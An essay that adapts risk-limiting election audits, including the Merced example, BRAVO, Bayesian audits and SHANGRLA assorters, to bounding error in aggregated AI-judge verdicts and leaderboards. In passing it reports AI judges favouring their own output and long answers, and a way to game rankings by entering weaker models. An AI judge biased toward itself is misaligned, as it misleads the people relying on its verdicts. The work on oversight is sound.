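# Risk-limiting election audits as a template for bounding error in aggregated AI judgments

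## Election audits and aggregated AI judgments

A risk-limiting audit checks the result of an election counted by machine. People draw paper ballots at random and read them by eye until the ballots give strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they don't find that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count decides the election. Before the audit starts, officials set the risk limit, which is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong winner. The audit never overturns a correct result. Seven US states required such audits as of August 2026, according to the MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*.

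Much of the evaluation of AI systems now resembles a vote count. A language model judges thousands of answers, software adds up the verdicts, and someone announces that one system is better than another. Nobody has read all the answers, because the model was used to avoid that work. The announced result may be wrong, and it would be useful to know how likely a wrong result is to go uncorrected.

### One audit from start to finish

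In November 2011, voters in Merced, California, chose a mayor from five candidates. The county's voting system reported 2,231 votes for Stan Thurston and 2,037 for the runner-up, Bill Blake. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) uses the audit that followed as its worked example.

The auditors wanted to compare individual ballots with the machine's reading of each one, but Merced's system could not report those readings. The county therefore made digital images of all 7,120 ballots, and a doctoral student, Kai Wang, wrote software to interpret them. Wang's totals were slightly higher than the official ones but gave the same winner, with a margin of 192 votes, or 2.7 percent of all ballots. Evidence that Wang's winner was right therefore also supported the official result. The auditors posted Wang's readings online before the audit so that anyone could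 check that they did not change afterwards.

The random draw came next. The county had prepared a ballot manifest, a list of the batches in storage and the number of ballots in each. The manifest matches each number in the draw to one particular ballot. If three batches hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots, number 254 is the 24th ballot in the second batch. Each of the four people present contributed two digits to a seed, and a published generator turned the seed into 198 numbers between 1 and 7,120. Anyone who knows the seed and the generator can repeat the draw and get the same ballots.

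The auditors set the sample size at 198 ballots to meet a risk limit of 10 percent. At Merced's margin, a sample with no misreadings would have needed 178 ballots, but they allowed for two small misreadings, one in the winner's favour and one against.

They then pulled the sampled ballots and read them by hand. Every reading matched the software's, so the audit stopped after the auditors had inspected less than 3 percent of the ballots. The same sample confirmed the winners of a city council contest. If the auditors had found ballots that the software had wrongly credited to Thurston, they would have needed a larger sample, and with enough such ballots they would have had to count all 7,120. The result of that count would have replaced the reported one.

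A risk-limiting audit assumes that the ballots in storage are the ones the voters cast. Lindeman and Stark warn that without good evidence of that, the audit "might be mere theater".

### Where the method came from

Election audits are older than the risk-limiting method. Since 1965, California has required counties to hand count the ballots in a random 1 percent of precincts. In *Conservative Statistical Post-Election Audits*, Stark (2008) acknowledged that such a check catches gross malfunctions but pointed out that no flat percentage below 100 gives high confidence in every contest. The sample a contest needs depends partly on how close it was.

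Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, also found a gap in the existing statistical work. That work mostly focused on how many precincts officials must check to have a good chance of finding at least one error, if there is enough error to change the winner. But hand counts routinely turn up small errors even when the reported winner is correct, and the existing rules did not cover what officials should do after finding one.

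Stark treated the audit as a test of the hypothesis that the reported outcome is wrong. Officials start by assuming that a full hand count would show a different winner. If the sample gives strong enough evidence against that assumption, they confirm the result. Otherwise, they count more ballots, and they continue until they either confirm the result or complete a full hand count. "Outcome" here means who won, not the exact vote totals, as explained in the teaching notes *Auditing Elections*.

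Stark published two more papers in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in 2009. One set out a procedure called CAST, for "canvass audits by sampling and testing", and the other derived measures of the strength of the evidence from common probability inequalities. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) cites both.

*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (Hall, Miratrix and colleagues, 2009) describes four pilot audits of real elections in three counties during 2008, all with a risk limit of 25 percent. The first checked Measure A, a school tax in Marin County that needed a two-thirds majority and exceeded that threshold by 298 votes. Officials rolled ten-sided dice to choose 12 of the 18 batches of ballots, and none of the hand tallies differed from the machine's by more than four votes. The count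 took under two days and cost $1,501, about 35 cents a ballot.

This was a lot of work for such a small contest, since the 12 batches held 4,336 ballots, most of those cast. In November the same county audited Measure B, which had passed by a wide margin with 121,295 people voting. That contest was about twenty times larger, but its audit stopped after 3,347 ballots because the result was not close. Hall and colleagues judged the methods of the day too complex for routine use on a large scale.

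The board of the American Statistical Association nonetheless endorsed risk-limiting audits in 2010, according to the association's *New National Academies Report Urges Paper Ballots, Recommends States Mandate Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021). The National Academies' *Securing the Vote* (2018) urged states to require these audits before certifying election results and to adopt them fully within a decade.

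### How AI judgments add up

The simplest AI judge is a language model with a prompt. It receives an answer or a pair of answers, along with any instructions and reference material from the evaluator, and returns a score, a preference or a critique. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists the uses for these verdicts: comparing models, supplying the reward signal when a model learns by trial and error, and filtering machine-written training data. In each case the total or average, such as the share of comparisons that one model wins, matters much more than any single verdict.

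Some evaluators use a panel of several models that judge the same item and decide by majority vote. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) studies how to rank such a panel's verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong. In other panels, such as the one You et al. describe, each verifier checks a different aspect of an answer and the system then combines their approvals. Leaderboards rank many models at once from accumulated scores or comparisons. In election terms, a leaderboard is a set of contests, one for each claim that one model outranks another.

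These judges are useful but not neutral. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, cite evidence that the order and length of answers bias them and that they favour their own output. *AURA* (2026), a method for deciding which verdicts people should check, starts from the observation that a judge's preference "is not the same object as a human preference".

Some researchers already check AI judgments by hand. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) presents an AI platform for brain-imaging research. The researchers hand-graded a random sample of 272 results, 20 percent of those their AI judges had scored. They agreed with the judge on 261, or 96 percent, and the 11 disagreements were all one-step differences in severity. This is good practice, but it is a flat-percentage audit, so Stark's complaint about California's 1 percent law also applies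 here. Whether 96 percent agreement is enough depends on how close the result was and which way the errors lean.

### Judges that help people judge

A panel still assumes that somebody could read an item and give the right verdict, but a long report or a large body of code may be too much for one reader. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modeling to address this in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A user first trains a simple AI agent with unaided feedback. That agent then helps the user evaluate a more capable one, which helps evaluate the next, and so on.

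Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every round of feedback would be too slow, so the user judges it with the help of assistant agents that summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each assistant has a narrower job than the novelist, and the user has trained each by the same method. Leike and colleagues left open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow as they passed from the narrower tasks to the broader one.

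Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, built something close to this at OpenAI. Their system summarised chunks of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. This formed a tree with passages of the book at the bottom and the final summary at the root. People gave feedback by comparing summaries at one point in the tree, looking only at the text the model had been given there. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the entire book would have cost over 50 times as much per data point. The whole-book summaries were plausible, and a few approached human quality, but they scored well below the individual steps that had produced them.

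An evaluation can have the same structure, with subquestions in place of chunks and a verdict at the root. We call this an *evaluation tree*. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, from a study that collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. In one condition, a model split each task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident of, and left the rest to the person. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into one response for the person to review.

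Groups of three raters were right on 62.5 percent of items without AI assistance and on 64.5 percent with it. But on the items that the model got wrong when working alone, the raters' accuracy was 36.2 percent without assistance and only 21.8 percent with it. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not account for all of the gap. Still, the pattern is a problem for using AI-assisted readers to audit an AI judge, because the readers did worst on the items the model got wrong, and an audit relies on readers to catch such errors.

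Removing the person entirely does not seem to solve the problem. In *RecurSE* (2026), a judge learns from rewards given by a copy of itself that checks its reasoning, without using outside labels. These rewards eventually stop being informative, and the checker becomes less faithful late in training even while accuracy on hard cases is still rising. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers it unclear whether recursive reward modeling and related methods work on the open-ended research tasks where people most want to use them.

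### Ballots and answer pairs

The two worlds line up as follows.

| General term | In an election | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A paper ballot | A pair of answers to the same prompt |
| Counting system | The scanner and its software | The AI judge or panel |
| Machine verdict | The vote the scanner recorded for one ballot | The preference the judge recorded for one pair |
| Reference reading | A careful hand reading of the ballot | A careful expert reading of the pair |
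| Outcome | Who won | Which model is better |
| Full count | A hand count of every ballot | Expert review of every pair |

Each row of this analogy needs an argument, and an invented example will help test them. Two models, A and B, have each answered the same 20,000 prompts. AI judges compare the 20,000 pairs of answers and prefer A in 52 percent of them, with no ties. A therefore wins 10,400 pairs and B wins 9,600, a margin of 800 pairs, or 4 percent. The reported outcome is that A is the better model. This outcome is correct if experts who read every pair would also prefer A more often than B.

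Suppose the experts would overturn 400 of the verdicts for A and none of the verdicts for B. The contest is then a tie, and overturning one more verdict for A would make B the winner. So errors in about 2 percent of the pairs can reverse the outcome if they all favor A. A judge that agrees with experts on 96 percent of pairs makes 800 errors here. Correcting them would turn A's lead into an equally large lead for B if they all favored A, but would leave the margin unchanged if they were split evenly between A and B, and the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish these cases.

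Risk-limiting audits solve this kind of problem for elections, and the arithmetic is the same whether an item is a ballot or a pair of essays. Other differences between the two may matter. Lindeman and Stark assume that every ballot has a correct interpretation, under rules that officials settle before the audit starts, but when Wu and colleagues had people judge which of two machine-written book summaries was better, the judges agreed with one another a little under 80 percent of the time. In an evaluation tree, the verdict at the root also rests on other verdicts, any of which may be wrong, whereas the reading of one ballot in Merced did not depend on the reading of another.

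No risk-limiting audit of a recursive AI evaluation appears to have been published as of December 2026. If experts read a random sample of the 20,000 pairs and stop when they find the evidence strong, can they still state in advance the maximum chance that a wrong verdict on A and B will stand?

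## A limit on wrong outcomes, not on errors

They can, if they are willing to read all 20,000 pairs when the sample is inconclusive. The maximum they state is the risk limit. Lindeman and Stark point out that it holds whether the wrong outcome comes from a software bug, a voter's mistake or deliberate fraud.

The chance that the risk limit caps comes only from the random draw. The ballots in storage don't change, and neither does the true winner, but the auditors might pull any of a huge number of different samples. Take one particular set of ballots that the reported winner lost. Some share of the possible samples would lead the auditors to stop and confirm the wrong result, and that share is the risk for that set of ballots. Since nobody knows which set is in storage, the limit has to hold for all of them:

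P(the audit confirms the outcome, given the true votes) ≤ α, for every set of true votes that makes the outcome wrong,

where α is the risk limit.

With two candidates, an audit is typically most likely to confirm a wrong outcome when the true result is an exact tie, according to *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (Huang, Rivest and colleagues, 2020). A tie is the wrong outcome closest to a win, and the risk drops quickly as the other candidate's true lead grows. Suppose the experts in the running example use BRAVO, which Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, calls the simplest and most widely tried method. They set a 5 percent risk limit and tune the test to A's reported share of 52 percent. If a full count would split evenly between A and B, the chance of wrongly confirming A is at most 5 percent. If it would give B 52 percent, the chance is at most 1 in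 8,000.

The definition admits some strange audits because it restricts only how often an audit lets a wrong outcome stand. *Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (Vora, 2019) gives the example of an audit that always demands a full hand count, which has no risk. An official could also roll a 20-sided die, confirm the result on a 20 and count every ballot otherwise. That audit has a risk limit of 5 percent, even though the official may confirm a result without looking at any ballots. Both audits are very expensive.

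A 5 percent risk limit therefore does not mean that auditors may misread 5 percent of the ballots. It also differs from a confidence interval, which gives a range for a number, such as the share of pairs in which experts prefer A. An audit can confirm that A won if there is strong evidence that A's share is above half, even if the experts are unsure whether it is 51 or 54 percent. Stark considers it practically impossible to get exact vote tallies right. If a confidence interval includes 50 percent, the analyst can still publish it, but auditors would have to keep reading.

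### Finding one error is not enough

Hall and colleagues describe a setting where the older goal of finding at least one error makes sense. If voters use touchscreen machines that also print a perfect paper record, the electronic and paper records should match exactly, so a single mismatch is a sign of serious trouble and a good reason to count all the paper. But they call occasional discrepancies "virtually inevitable" when voters mark ballots by hand.

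An audit of this older kind limits risk only if the auditors order a full count whenever they find any error. That rule would work badly for an AI judge, as the running example shows. B can have tied A only if at least 400 verdicts, 2 percent of the total, are wrong. If that many are wrong, a random sample of 149 pairs has a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong verdict. The experts could therefore run a valid audit with a 5 percent risk limit by reading 149 pairs, confirming A if they agree with every verdict, and reading all the pairs otherwise.

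Now suppose that the judge is right on 96 percent of pairs and that its errors cancel out, so A did win. The experts would still find at least one error in more than 99 out of 100 such samples. They would almost always have to read all 20,000 pairs to confirm a correct result.

Hall and colleagues ask instead whether, if the outcome were wrong, the auditors would very probably have found more error than they did. An audit based on this question can find mistakes and still stop early. The size of the first sample then affects only how much work the audit takes. Limiting the risk depends on a sound rule for when to stop and when to continue.

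Most state laws at the time lacked such a rule. North Carolina's called for a sample "chosen to produce a statistically significant result", wording that Hall and colleagues say makes no sense to a statistician. New Jersey's let auditors assume that machines had miscounted at most 20 percent of the votes in any one district. On that assumption, an error large enough to change the winner must be spread over many districts, which makes it easier to find. If the assumption is false, a few badly miscounted districts can change the winner, and a small sample can easily miss them. An evaluator who assumes that an AI judge's mistakes are spread evenly across topics takes the same risk, since the judge may be excellent on most topics and very poor on one.

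### An accurate judge can pick the wrong winner

An accuracy figure leaves out which way a judge's errors lean, and a little algebra shows when that changes the winner in the running example. Let *a* be the number of verdicts that wrongly favour A, and *b* the number that wrongly favour B. The judge's error rate is (*a* + *b*) / 20,000. Correcting a verdict that wrongly favours A takes one pair from A and gives it to B, which cuts A's lead by two. So

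A's true lead = 800 − 2(*a* − *b*).

The error rate depends on *a* + *b*, but the outcome depends on *a* − *b*. A's reported win is wrong if *a* − *b* is at least 400.

A judge that errs on 3 percent of pairs, always in A's favour, makes 600 errors, and correcting them turns the result into a win for B by 10,200 to 9,800. Another judge errs on 20 percent of pairs, with 2,000 errors in each direction, but its winner is right because correcting those errors leaves A's lead at 800. Choosing the more accurate judge would therefore give the wrong winner here. Accuracy guarantees the outcome only if the error rate is below half the margin, here 2 percent.

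Errors rarely balance this exactly. Suppose instead that the judge has a 20 percent chance of getting any pair wrong, whichever answer is better. The stronger model wins more pairs, so it loses more wins to these errors than it gains. If A's reported share were 52 percent, its true share would be about 53.3 percent. Such errors tend to shrink the reported lead. The errors to worry about are those that favor one model, such as a preference for long answers when A writes longer ones.

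### How far to trust a confirmed outcome

Lindeman and Stark warn that people sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final outcome is wrong. To see the difference, suppose auditors check 1,000 reported outcomes at a 5 percent risk limit, and a sample is enough to confirm every correct outcome.

| Wrong outcomes among 1,000 reported | Most wrong outcomes expected to survive | Correct outcomes confirmed | Wrong share of confirmed outcomes, at most |
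|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 950 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 25 | 500 | 4.8% |
| 950 | 47.5 | 50 | 49% |

In every row, the audits catch at least 95 percent of the wrong outcomes on average. But when 950 of the reported outcomes are wrong, so few are correct that nearly half of the confirmed outcomes may be wrong.

The risk limit does bound the expected number of wrong final outcomes across the whole batch. Even if 950 of the 1,000 reports are wrong, that number is at most 47.5, because full counts correct the rest. This is reassuring for whoever runs the system, but someone looking at one result that passed on a sample can't work out from the risk limit alone how likely that result is to be wrong.

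The share of passing outcomes that are wrong also depends on how often correct outcomes pass. The official with the 20-sided die confirms one in 20 correct outcomes and one in 20 wrong ones without a count, so outcomes that pass this audit are wrong as often as outcomes were before it.

The share of reported outcomes that are wrong is hard to guess for AI evaluations, and it probably varies a lot. An evaluator who compares a new model with a much weaker one will seldom announce the wrong winner, but one who compares two versions of the same model, using a judge that favors long answers, may do so often. Even if both run audits with the same risk limit, a confirmed result from the second evaluator deserves less trust.

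### Audits that do give a probability

*A Bayesian Method for Auditing Elections* (Rivest and Shen, 2012) proposed a different kind of audit, which stops when the probability that the reported winner lost is low enough. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) gives an example with 254 votes in which B is the reported winner. The auditors have read 54 of the votes and found 31 for B and 23 for A.

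The auditors don't know what the other 200 votes look like, so a computer simulates them many times. Each time, it randomly raises or lowers the two sample counts by about as much as chance in the sampling could explain. It converts the new counts into proportions and draws 200 votes in those proportions. Then it adds the 54 real votes and checks who wins. A won in 114,783 of a million simulations, so the auditors put the chance that B really lost at 11.48 percent. This was above their 5 percent limit, so they had to read more votes.

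An ordinary risk-limiting audit can't produce such a figure, because it treats the true winner as fixed but unknown. To give each candidate a probability of being the true winner, auditors need a prior, an assumption about how likely each possible tally was before they read any ballots. Rivest requires the prior to treat all candidates alike and advises keeping it weak, so that the sample soon outweighs it. One suggested prior has the weight of half a vote for each candidate. For two-candidate audits that compare hand readings with the machine's, Rivest suggests a prior that amounts to expecting errors on about 1 percent of ballots, with as much weight as 102 real ballots. An evaluator would have to choose and justify similar figures for an AI judge.

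Bayesian audits work with any rule for choosing a winner, however complicated, because the computer only has to apply the rule to each imaginary tally. They also let auditors who run out of time publish a result, such as an 80 percent chance that the reported winner won.

Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2020), in *Bayesian Audits Are Average But Risk-Limiting Audits are Above Average*, object that this probability doesn't exist until somebody invents a prior. They add that keeping it low does not, in general, ensure a large chance of correcting a wrong outcome in the election at hand. Vora's explanation is that the probability is a weighted average of the risks for all the tallies that would make the outcome wrong. Many of those tallies are heavy defeats for the reported winner, which an audit would easily catch, so they pull the average down. If the reported winner actually lost narrowly, the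 risk may be much higher than the average, and the auditors can't tell whether that happened.

Huang, Rivest and colleagues measured the gap for a contest with 20,000 ballots, the same as the number of pairs in the running example. Auditors could read up to 2,000 ballots before turning to a full count, and the prior treated all vote shares as equally likely. To keep the largest risk at 5 percent, the auditors could not stop until the computed probability of a wrong outcome fell to 0.2 percent.

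A Bayesian audit can limit risk if the auditors set its threshold strictly enough. They can also choose a prior that makes the threshold and the risk limit nearly equal. Vora does this by assuming that if the reported winner lost, it was by the smallest possible margin, so the average covers only the worst case. Huang, Rivest and colleagues show that with a prior that gives a tie a probability of one half, a threshold of about 4.8 percent corresponds to a risk limit of 5 percent. These figures match the table's middle row, where half of the reported outcomes are wrong.

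Rivest sees both kinds of audit as useful. For a public claim that A beats B, the risk limit seems better, because a sceptic can accept it without accepting anyone's prior. A company deciding which of its own models to release might reasonably prefer a probability, especially if it has checked enough past evaluations to know how often they were wrong.

### What exactly did the evaluation decide?

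Election law settles what a contest decides, but an evaluator has to choose which claim to test. If A wins 52 percent of the 20,000 verdicts, the evaluator could claim that A wins more pairs than B, that A wins at least 51.5 percent of them, or that A wins exactly 52 percent. The claim that A wins more pairs is true as long as errors in A's favour outnumber errors in B's favour by fewer than 400. The 51.5 percent claim fails if the excess is 101 or more. The claim of exactly 52 percent fails if the two kinds of error differ in number by even one, so confirming it would take nearly a full count.

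All three claims apply only to these 20,000 pairs. The ballots in an election are all the votes there are, whereas the prompts in an evaluation are usually a small selection of what people might ask. An audit can show that A won on this selection, but not whether A would win on another.

Leaderboard rankings are stronger claims, and some are extremely fragile. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers from different models, has ranked models with the Bradley–Terry formula. Each model *i* has a score θᵢ, and its chance of beating model *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). Software finds the scores that best fit the votes and sorts the models by them.

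Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the order of the models. Because trying every possible set would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. Any change they report is therefore real, but the method can miss smaller sets that would also change the order.

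Removing 2 of 57,477 votes replaced GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview at the top of the ranking. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th, so neither compared the top two. Removing three votes changed the top five. When AI judges supplied the verdicts for Chatbot Arena, removing 9 of 49,938 changed the leader.

The ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 expert verdicts, or 40 of 2,400 AI verdicts. Huang, Shen and colleagues found no consistent difference between human and AI judges. Rankings were more fragile where the scores were closer.

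These are worst cases. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly change nothing, and the two decisive votes may have been sincere, even if another AI model considered them unusual. But a risk-limiting audit has to allow for the worst case, because the auditors don't know in advance which votes are wrong. If two votes decide first place, experts would have to read about 44,600 of the 57,477 votes to have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one of those two.

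Leaderboard operators could make the more modest claim that five named models are the top five in some order. That claim is true if each of the five outscores every model outside the group. With 50 models on the board, this requires 5 × 45 = 225 comparisons, and an error in any one of them makes the announced top five wrong.

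## Turning an outcome into averages that can be tested

In an election that fills five seats from 50 candidates, the reported winners really won only if each of them beat each of the 45 losers, which again makes 225 comparisons. Auditors can check them all with one random sample. Stark (2020), in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, showed how to restate these comparisons, and the winning conditions of many other voting rules, as claims about averages. Auditors in San Francisco had piloted the method, called SHANGRLA after the paper's title, in November 2019.

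Auditors first choose *assertions*, statements about the whole set of ballots that, if all true, guarantee the outcome. For each assertion they write an *assorter*, a function that gives every ballot a number between zero and a fixed maximum. The assertion is true exactly when the average of these numbers over all ballots is above one half. The auditors then try to reject the hypothesis that the average is one half or less, using a test that stays valid however often they look at the data.

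*Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (Blom, Budurushi and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The auditors apply every assorter to each ballot they read. When they reject the hypothesis that an assertion is false, they cross that assertion off the list, and they confirm the outcome once they have crossed off every assertion. They can also stop sampling at any time and count every ballot, since doing so can't increase the risk.

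### From readings to numbers

For a contest between A and B, the assorter is

(v_A − v_B + 1) / 2,

where v_A is 1 if the ballot shows a vote for A and 0 if it does not, and v_B does the same for B. A vote for A scores 1, a vote for B scores 0, and anything else scores one half.

In the running example, the AI judges' verdicts on the 20,000 pairs average 0.52, and the assertion is that the experts' readings would average more than 0.5. The formula also allows for ties. If the experts preferred A in 9,000 pairs and B in 8,800, and called the other 2,200 ties, the average would be (9,000 + 1,100) / 20,000 = 0.505. A would have won with the experts preferring it in only 45 percent of the pairs.

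Some proposals need a supermajority, meaning more than a share *f* of the valid votes, where *f* is greater than one half. For these, Stark's assorter gives 1/(2*f*) to a vote in favour, 0 to a vote against and one half to an invalid ballot. If a share *p* of the valid votes are in favour, the valid votes average *p*/(2*f*), which is above one half exactly when *p* is above *f*. Marin County's Measure A had a two-thirds requirement, so a yes vote scores 3/4.

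The same assorter can check a claim that an AI system fails on fewer than 1 percent of its tasks. This means it passes on more than 99 percent, so *f* is 0.99. Each pass scores 1/(2 × 0.99), or about 0.505, and each failure scores 0. Because a pass scores only about 0.005 above one half, it takes 99 passes to bring the average back to one half after one failure.

Suppose the experts draw tasks at random, with replacement, and every task they read passes. If the true failure rate were 1 percent or more, the chance of *n* passes in a row would be at most 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 5.004 percent for 298 passes and 4.95 percent for 299. At a 5 percent risk limit, 299 straight passes therefore confirm the claim.

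A system can easily meet the standard and still fail at least one of 299 checks. Its chance of passing all 299 is only 22 percent if its true failure rate is 0.5 percent, and 74 percent if the rate is 0.1 percent. If it fails any, the experts need a larger sample to confirm the claim.

*AILuminate* (2025) describes a stricter threshold used in a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. A panel of AI evaluators labels a system's responses as violating or acceptable, and the top grade, "Excellent", allows at most 0.1 percent violating responses. To confirm at a 5 percent risk limit that a system was below that rate, experts would have to judge 2,995 responses in a row acceptable. The benchmark's designers consider evaluator error the largest source of error they have seen, and their error band for a system can span several grades.

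### Scores and weighted sums

Blom and colleagues give a recipe that covers many more outcomes. It works whenever an assertion can be written as a weighted sum of totals that must be greater than zero. Let *g* be one item's contribution to that sum, and let −*m* be the lowest contribution any item can make. The assorter is then

(*g* + *m*) / (2*m*).

It is never negative, and its average exceeds one half exactly when the sum is above zero.

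With points scoring, *g* is A's score minus B's, and *m* is the highest possible score. If experts score answers from 0 to 10 and give A an 8 and B a 6, the pair's value is (8 − 6 + 10) / 20 = 0.6. The average value over all pairs is above one half if A's mean score is higher than B's.

The same method works for most of the benchmark's other grades, because they compare a system's violation rate with that of a reference system. "Very Good" means at most half the reference rate. If both systems answer the same prompts, a prompt scores 3/4 when only the reference system's response violates the rules, 1/4 when both do, 0 when only the tested system's does, and 1/2 when neither does. An average above one half means the tested system's rate is less than half the reference rate. A system at exactly half the reference rate would also earn the grade, but the assertion that the average is above one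 half would be false, so confirming the grade would normally take a full count.

The recipe needs a lower limit on what each item can contribute. Stark points out that without a limit on the error in a single ballot, one extreme value could make the outcome wrong, and ruling that out would take a prohibitively large sample. This makes money an awkward measure. If an evaluator ranks purchasing agents by how much they save, one disastrous purchase that nobody has checked could outweigh thousands of good ones. The evaluator could cap the loss counted for any one purchase, but the audit would then be testing a different claim.

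### Many assertions, one risk limit

Suppose ten models answer the same prompts and the evaluator announces that model M has the highest mean mark. This outcome needs nine assertions, one for each rival that M must beat. An item is now a prompt with all ten answers. Once the experts have marked those answers, they can apply all nine assorters.

People who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter. An evaluator who tests ten new models against an old one, and announces an improvement whenever a test passes, has ten chances to make a false announcement. If no model is better and each independent test has a 5 percent error rate, the chance of at least one false announcement is about 40 percent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. With 225 comparisons and an overall limit of 5 percent, each test could have an error rate of at most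 about 0.02 percent.

SHANGRLA needs no such correction, and the proof is short. Suppose the reported outcome is wrong. The assertions would guarantee the outcome if they were all true, so at least one of them must be false. Pick one of the false ones and call it F. The audit confirms the outcome only if it rejects every opposing hypothesis, including the one opposed to F, which is true. Therefore

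P(the audit rejects every opposing hypothesis) ≤ P(it rejects the one opposed to F) ≤ α.

The argument works for any number of assertions. It doesn't require the tests to be independent, so the auditors can use the same sample for all of them.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved the same result for factory goods. A standard for upholstery fabric listed nine requirements, including strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. A buyer who tests each requirement at level α, and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test, has at most an α chance of accepting fabric that doesn't meet the standard. In typical cases, the risk is highest when the fabric just misses one requirement and easily meets the others. An error about model M is likewise hardest to catch when M narrowly loses to one rival and easily beats the other eight.

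The guarantee covers only the whole outcome. If the experts run out of money after confirming six of the nine assertions, they can't publish those six at the same risk limit, because they would be announcing whichever assertions happened to pass. To be able to publish a partial result, they should test each assertion at one-ninth of the risk limit from the start.

Adding assertions can also make an audit longer, because the assertion with the smallest margin usually determines how many ballots auditors must check. Blom and colleagues estimated sample sizes for local elections in the German state of Hesse, where parties first receive whole seats in proportion to their votes and the last few seats go to the parties with the largest remainders. In the Bergstrasse district, at a 5 percent risk limit, checking only the whole seats would take about 19 ballots, while checking every seat would take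 5,329. In Limburg-Weilburg, a remainder of 24,267 votes won a seat and one of 24,205 did not. One ballot there could carry up to 71 votes, so a single misread ballot might have changed the result, and only a full count could confirm it.

A complete ranking of the ten models would also need only nine assertions, since each model only has to beat the one ranked just below it. But if the eighth and ninth models were almost tied, the experts might have to read everything to confirm their order. An evaluator who only cares which model is best should announce only the winner, so that the experts don't have to confirm the order of the rest.

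### Assertions that ask for too much

For contests decided by votes, shares or points, Stark's assertions are all true if and only if the outcome is correct. For some other rules, such as instant-runoff voting, the known assertions are sufficient but not necessary for a correct outcome. *A First Approach to Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2021) points out that the announced result may be correct even if some of these assertions are false.

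This can be a drawback in audits that only count mismatches between the machine's records and the hand readings. *Doing More With Less* (2025) builds such audits on the required-share assorter. In the running example, the assertion would be that the experts agree with more than 98 percent of the judge's verdicts, which would guarantee that A won.

It isn't necessary, though. The assertion is false for the judge that is right on 96 percent of pairs and whose errors cancel out, so the experts would very probably need a full count to confirm A's win. The two-way assorter avoids this problem because it depends on how many pairs A won, regardless of what the judge recorded.

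Assertions too weak to guarantee the outcome are more dangerous. An evaluator might test model M only against the runner-up, because that was the closest contest. If the judge badly underrated the third-place model, which is really the best of the ten, the audit could confirm M almost every time. The test would work as designed, but beating the runner-up doesn't show that M is the best. Blom and colleagues suspect that no general method exists for finding a sufficient set of assertions, so someone has to work out a proof for each kind of outcome.

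### Medians

Some claims about medians can be rewritten as claims about averages. Model A's median mark is above 7 if more than half of its answers score above 7, so an assorter can give 1 to each mark above 7 and 0 to the rest.

Comparing two medians is harder. Suppose the reported medians are 8 for A and 7 for B, on a scale of whole marks. A has the higher median if more than half of its answers earn more than 7 and more than half of B's earn 7 or less. These two assertions are sufficient but not necessary. If the experts' medians were 9 and 8, A would still be ahead, but the assertion about B would be false.

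The experts could test a second cutoff, 8, and confirm the outcome if either cutoff passed. But they would then have two ways to confirm a wrong outcome, so the proof above would no longer apply. They could solve this by splitting the risk limit, with 2.5 percent for each cutoff. SHANGRLA did not provide for such either-or conditions when Blom and colleagues wrote.

### Bradley–Terry ratings

Leaderboards that use Bradley–Terry ratings are harder to audit because the software fits all the ratings together. The audit is easy in one case, when every two models meet equally often. The ratings then put the models in the same order as their win totals, and the two-way assorter can check that order. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) explain in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the fitted ratings give each model an expected number of wins equal to its actual number. A model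 with a higher rating also has a higher sum of win probabilities over all opponents (*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, 2026), and with equally frequent meetings this sum is proportional to the model's number of wins.

Without a balanced schedule, a model's rating also depends on which opponents it faced. Suppose X beat a strong model S in 60 of 100 comparisons, Y beat a weak model W in 80 of 100, and S beat W in 90 of 100. Y has more wins, but X gets the higher rating because its fitted odds of beating W are (60/40) × (90/10), or 13.5 to 1, while Y's are 4 to 1. If the experts then find that S beat W only 72 times, X's odds drop to about 3.9 to 1 and Y moves ahead, even though no verdict in X's or Y's own comparisons has changed.

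X's lead depends on a product of ratios, which is not an average over items. An evaluator could avoid this problem by ranking models on their average win rate, with equal weight for each opponent. If every pair of models has been compared, this rule fits the recipe for weighted sums. But Huang, Shen and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can push a model up such a ranking by entering many slightly weaker models for it to beat.

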